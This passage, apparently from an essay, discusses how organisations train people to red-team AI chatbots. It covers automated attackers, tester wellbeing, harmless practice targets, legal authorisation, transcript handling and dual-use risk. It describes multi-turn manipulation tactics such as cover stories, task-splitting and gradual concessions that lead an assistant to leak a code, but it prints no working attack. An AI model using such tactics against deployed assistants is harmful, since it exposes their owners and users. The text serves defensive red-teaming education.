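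Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, thinks human expertise "will still be very important", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*. Developers are still paying for that expertise. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Reflection AI model, the contest that supplied GPT-Red's human baseline ran again in July and August 2026, and Reflection AI was among the sponsors of a later bug bounty. This shows that developers expect people to find flaws, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws an automated attacker would have missed.

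Models could eventually take over any of these jobs. OpenAI's earlier post already described using them to suggest objectives and to judge whether attacks had worked. A model can list many things that might go wrong at a bookshop, but it is less likely to include the fact that the staff code also opens the stockroom, unless someone has written that down.

### Finding flaws and judging them

The second case is strong, but it mostly supports teaching people to write clear objectives and judge replies, which they can practise without manipulating an assistant. A shop manager who has never attacked a chatbot may be the best person to say what it must not reveal. Much of the disagreement comes from using "red-team training" to mean teaching either these skills or manipulation.

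Automated attackers make human judgment more important. A program can hold thousands of conversations with the bookshop assistant overnight, but a person still has to separate the real leaks from the false alarms raised by the program's automated judge. Someone who can't tell a leaked code from a harmless discussion of codes will send engineers to fix problems that don't exist.

For most engineers and reviewers, a short session of manipulating an assistant themselves, followed by much more practice reading transcripts, seems sensible. The session shows them how an assistant's small concessions build up, which is harder to appreciate from a slide. It isn't known how much hands-on practice they need before they can read transcripts well, but an afternoon may be enough.

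Specialists have better reasons to practise the attack itself. They may have to test an application that their tools can't operate, or look for a kind of failure that nobody has described yet. Their skill can also make an automated attacker more useful, since Wallace and colleagues report that examples or broad advice on strategy steer GPT-Red's attacks well. A tester who finds a new approach by hand could then have the program generate variations of it.

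Whether that justifies a long course depends on what the specialists find that the program misses, not on how many flaws they find in total. Suppose the bookshop runs its program and, separately, gives its trained testers two days with the same assistant. The program finds twelve confirmed weaknesses, and the testers find five, three of which the program missed. If those three are trivial, the shop should probably spend next year's training budget on reviewers. If one of them lets a customer get the discount code by chatting about birthday presents for six turns, the two days were worth the money.

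## What can go wrong in an exercise, and how is it prevented?

Testers who spend two days coaxing a discount code out of the bookshop assistant are more likely to get bored than upset. Trying to elicit abusive or violent content is harder on them, because they have to read each reply closely and then work out how to get a worse one.

### Strain on the people who play the manipulator

Few studies have measured this strain. The one closest to a multi-turn exercise is *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), from KAIST, the Korean university that gave its red-teamers strategy cards. The researchers recruited 20 people from regional universities, whose students and graduates face widespread prejudice in South Korea, and asked them to make chatbots express that prejudice. In 45-minute sessions, the participants made 82 attempts,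 averaging 6.7 turns each, and 52 succeeded.

Participants rated their distress before and after the task. On average, it rose by slightly more than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is a large effect by the usual convention. Negative feelings rose almost as much, but self-esteem did not clearly change. Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that the future might not turn out well.

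The participants were reading insults about themselves, and no comparison group did equally tiring work without the insults. An engineer who asks a chatbot for violent stories may well find the work easier. But the researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an unscreened class could include people who would react more strongly.

Kim and colleagues also warned participants about the content twice, let them stop at any time with full pay, and had researchers with counselling training watch for distress. Afterwards, participants had a breathing exercise, a debriefing and a week's access to free counselling. Nobody reported lasting distress. However, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues warn in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) against assuming that nobody needs therapy because nobody uses it. Stigma or worries about their jobs can also keep people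 from seeking help.

Fourteen of the 20 participants wanted more than 45 minutes. Someone absorbed in an attack may be a poor judge of when to stop, so the organiser should set a time limit and let people leave early.

Playing the manipulator may strain people in a different way from reading the results. A red-teamer helps to make the material, whereas content moderators mostly review what other people have posted online. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) connects this with moral injury, the distress of having acted against one's own moral beliefs. It cites a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was computer-generated. Participants showed physical signs of stress even when the learner communicated only by text, though less than when they could see and hear her.

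Pendse and colleagues borrow several remedies from other professions. Actors "de-role" after a performance by doing something that separates them from the character. A red-teamer could use a separate computer profile for attacks and talk with colleagues afterwards about how the work felt, as well as what succeeded. Managers could vary the assignments, as some do for social workers. These measures cost little, but Pendse and colleagues propose them by analogy and did not test them on red-teamers.

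The data on content moderators are better. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and 29% had low wellbeing. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering), but their general distress was not clearly different. Moderators who worried about confidentiality had worse results on every measure.

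A survey taken at one time can't show cause and effect. A third of these moderators had also seen child sexual abuse material, which no training course needs. The comparison with moderators fits a reviewer who reads flagged conversations every day much better than a trainee on a two-day course. Automating the attacks doesn't remove exposure to disturbing material. Feffer and colleagues used programs for all their attacks but still had to read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm when they checked the output.

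Employees may also find it harder to refuse an exercise than paid volunteers do. *Locating Risk* (2025), based on interviews with 23 people who design similar tasks for crowdworkers, reports that the field has no standard procedures for warnings and consent. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft recommend giving testers ways to disengage and mental health support. An employer could describe the content before people sign up, offer another exercise that counts equally, and have someone other than the trainee's manager handle requests to switch.

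### Dangerous output and harmless substitutes

If a trainee reaches a harmful objective, the harmful text is then in her chat window, in the application's logs and perhaps on the classroom screen. In their experiments, Feffer and colleagues obtained a story containing real technical detail about making ricin, a poison. They printed only enough to show that the detail was there and cut the text before the steps that someone could follow.

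An exercise can avoid producing dangerous text by having trainees try to make the model reveal a secret word or break an arbitrary house rule. Planning the conversation, reading refusals and writing up the result take much the same skill as they would if the forbidden text were dangerous.

Exercises with harmless objectives leave most of the model's safety training untested. They also don't test filters for categories such as violence or self-harm, because a harmless target, such as an author's name, doesn't fall into any of them. Staff also get little practice in judging content, such as deciding whether a vague answer about violence would help anyone cause harm.

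Practice on one subject may not transfer easily to another. Kim and colleagues illustrated their attack templates with unrelated topics to avoid steering participants towards particular strategies. Participants found the templates helpful but said that examples about the prejudice they were testing for would have worked better. The study didn't compare the two kinds of example.

An organiser can close part of the gap by forbidding a harmless subject. Suppose the bookshop's practice assistant must never explain how to bake bread, and a filter blocks baking instructions. Trainees then have to get past a filter that detects a subject instead of one word, and the judge has to decide whether three partial answers add up to a usable recipe. The provider's own safety training is the only part the exercise still doesn't test.

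Some specialists do have to test that training. A small group of volunteers could do so on an isolated system, with a judge who ends each conversation once the model starts to give harmful detail. A model may begin confidently and then produce nonsense, so stopping early will count some useless answers as successes. That inaccuracy is acceptable in a class. An assessment may need an expert to read the full answer, but the rest of the group doesn't need to see it.

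### Permission to test

A trainee who practises on another company's live chatbot may break its terms of service, and possibly the law. Under computer crime laws, liability generally depends on whether access was authorised. Persuading a public chatbot to swear probably would not count as unauthorised access, but persuading it to open another customer's order might well.

Written authorisation should be in place before anyone types a message. For the library, one page could list the test copy, the trainees, the dates, the permitted methods and a person to call if something goes wrong. It should also state what is out of scope, such as borrowers' real accounts. The director, or someone else with authority over the system, has to sign it, since an instructor can't give permission on the library's behalf.

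An isolated target limits the damage when a trainee succeeds. The bookshop's practice assistant can have fictional customer records, an email tool that only writes to a log, and a discount code that doesn't work at the till. It should also use a separate account with the model's provider, so that the real shop's assistant will keep working if the provider's automatic checks wrongly flag the exercise as criminal activity and suspend the account.

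The provider's permission matters too, because the bookshop doesn't own the model. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, received no reply, and left those models out, which narrowed the study.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage independent safety research by implicitly threatening to ban researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies commit to a legal safe harbour, which protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects their accounts from closure. The company should not be the only judge of good faith, since it has an interest in calling embarrassing research malicious.

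In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a version that companies can adopt for their own AI systems. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing as authorised, promises not to sue, grants limited exemptions from its terms and supports researchers if someone else takes action against them. HackerOne says the company may not withdraw the protection retroactively. The protection covers only systems the company owns or controls, and it doesn't add to what testers may attack. A bookshop could therefore authorise tests of its own prompt and filters, but it couldn't waive the model provider's terms.

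Legal protection for testers is less certain. In 2022, the US Justice Department said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who gets a chatbot to produce abuse may not have found a security flaw in the usual sense.

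Researchers also sought an exemption from the US ban on bypassing digital locks that protect copyrighted works. The Copyright Office refused in October 2024. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the Office reasoned that the obstacles came from companies' terms of service, which an exemption would not change. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the decision's clarification that these research techniques don't violate the ban.

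*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten bills from seven states, including four that had become law. The bills don't make researchers liable, but they also don't protect good-faith security research done with a frontier model's help. Connecticut's comes closest because it defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access, which excludes authorised tests. Disclose.io infers that the other bills may encourage developers to refuse ambiguous security requests, even from people with permission to test.

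In Britain, the security minister promised in December 2025 to protect researchers who report vulnerabilities and follow certain safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025). The government included the reform in its National Security Bill in May 2026. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, called the proposal "much narrower" than the legal defence researchers had hoped for, according to The Record. A course organiser shouldn't rely on protection that may arrive later, especially when a signed page and a practice copy avoid most of the problem.

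### Reporting flaws and storing transcripts

A leaked transcript of a successful attempt would give outsiders a working method and its result. They might condense the conversation into a single message, as Ha and colleagues did with other conversations. But old attacks often fail on newer models, as in Uchibeke's replay, so a leak is probably most dangerous before the owner repairs the flaw.

If the weakness lies in the bookshop's prompt or filter, the bookshop's engineers need a report. If the model produces something that its provider forbids everywhere, the provider needs one too. OpenAI has a channel for reporting vulnerabilities and pays rewards for some of them. Anthropic's policy, as CyberScoop describes it, asks researchers to do only what is necessary to prove that a vulnerability exists and to coordinate the timing of any publication. Under that policy, a trainee who has shown that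 a flaw is real should stop, even if she could score more points in the exercise by producing further examples.

Published research offers some models for handling the records. Feffer and colleagues share their raw attacks and replies only on request, with researchers and developers' safety teams, and plan to notify the developers of the five main target models before any release. Li, Han and colleagues removed sensitive items from their collection of human jailbreaks and, before publishing, notified the people who had built the defences.

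A course can keep two versions of a transcript. The full version goes to the people repairing the flaw, in a folder that few others can open, and has a set deletion date. The class gets a version that describes what each turn did but omits any dangerous output.

Secrecy can conflict with trainees' wellbeing. Gillespie and colleagues note that non-disclosure agreements have kept content moderators from speaking about their working conditions. Pendse and colleagues suggest that such agreements may not cover feelings, so red-teamers from different companies could discuss theirs without revealing a vulnerability in a system. A nervous trainee is unlikely to rely on that possibility, so the agreement should explicitly allow her to talk to a doctor, a counsellor or her family about how the work affected her.

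### Do the courses train attackers?

Someone who learns to manipulate a practice assistant could use the skill on a real one. The usual reply is that the techniques are already public. Li and colleagues found 45 published multi-turn methods, and the criminals in Biasini's logs split tasks and invented cover stories with no sign that they had been trained. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list four major red-teaming datasets released between 2022 and 2024.

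These datasets give the reply limited support, because three of the four contain adversarial strings, question-and-answer pairs or test cases. These provide plenty of forbidden requests but little guidance on holding a conversation. A course also offers practice and feedback, which a published paper can't provide. If its organisers advertise a skill that people won't get from reading, they can't consistently claim that an attacker would gain nothing from attending.

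Feffer and colleagues judge that publishing their work adds little risk, and Li, Han and colleagues judge the same of theirs. These judgements are plausible, but both groups wanted to publish, and neither measured what an attacker would gain. That gain would be hard to measure, for the same reason that nobody knows how much the courses teach honest trainees.

Teaching these methods to a company's own staff seems to add little risk, because a bookshop employee who wants to misuse the discount code already knows it. Students in an open online course may not have such inside knowledge, and checking their names at registration wouldn't reveal their intentions. The organisers have more control over the material than over who enrols. General methods are easy to find elsewhere, so withholding them would mostly inconvenience defenders. But organisers should keep a working attack sequence against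 a named product out of the slides until the owner has fixed the flaw. The instructor can then show the sequence on the repaired version, where trainees also see which change stopped it.
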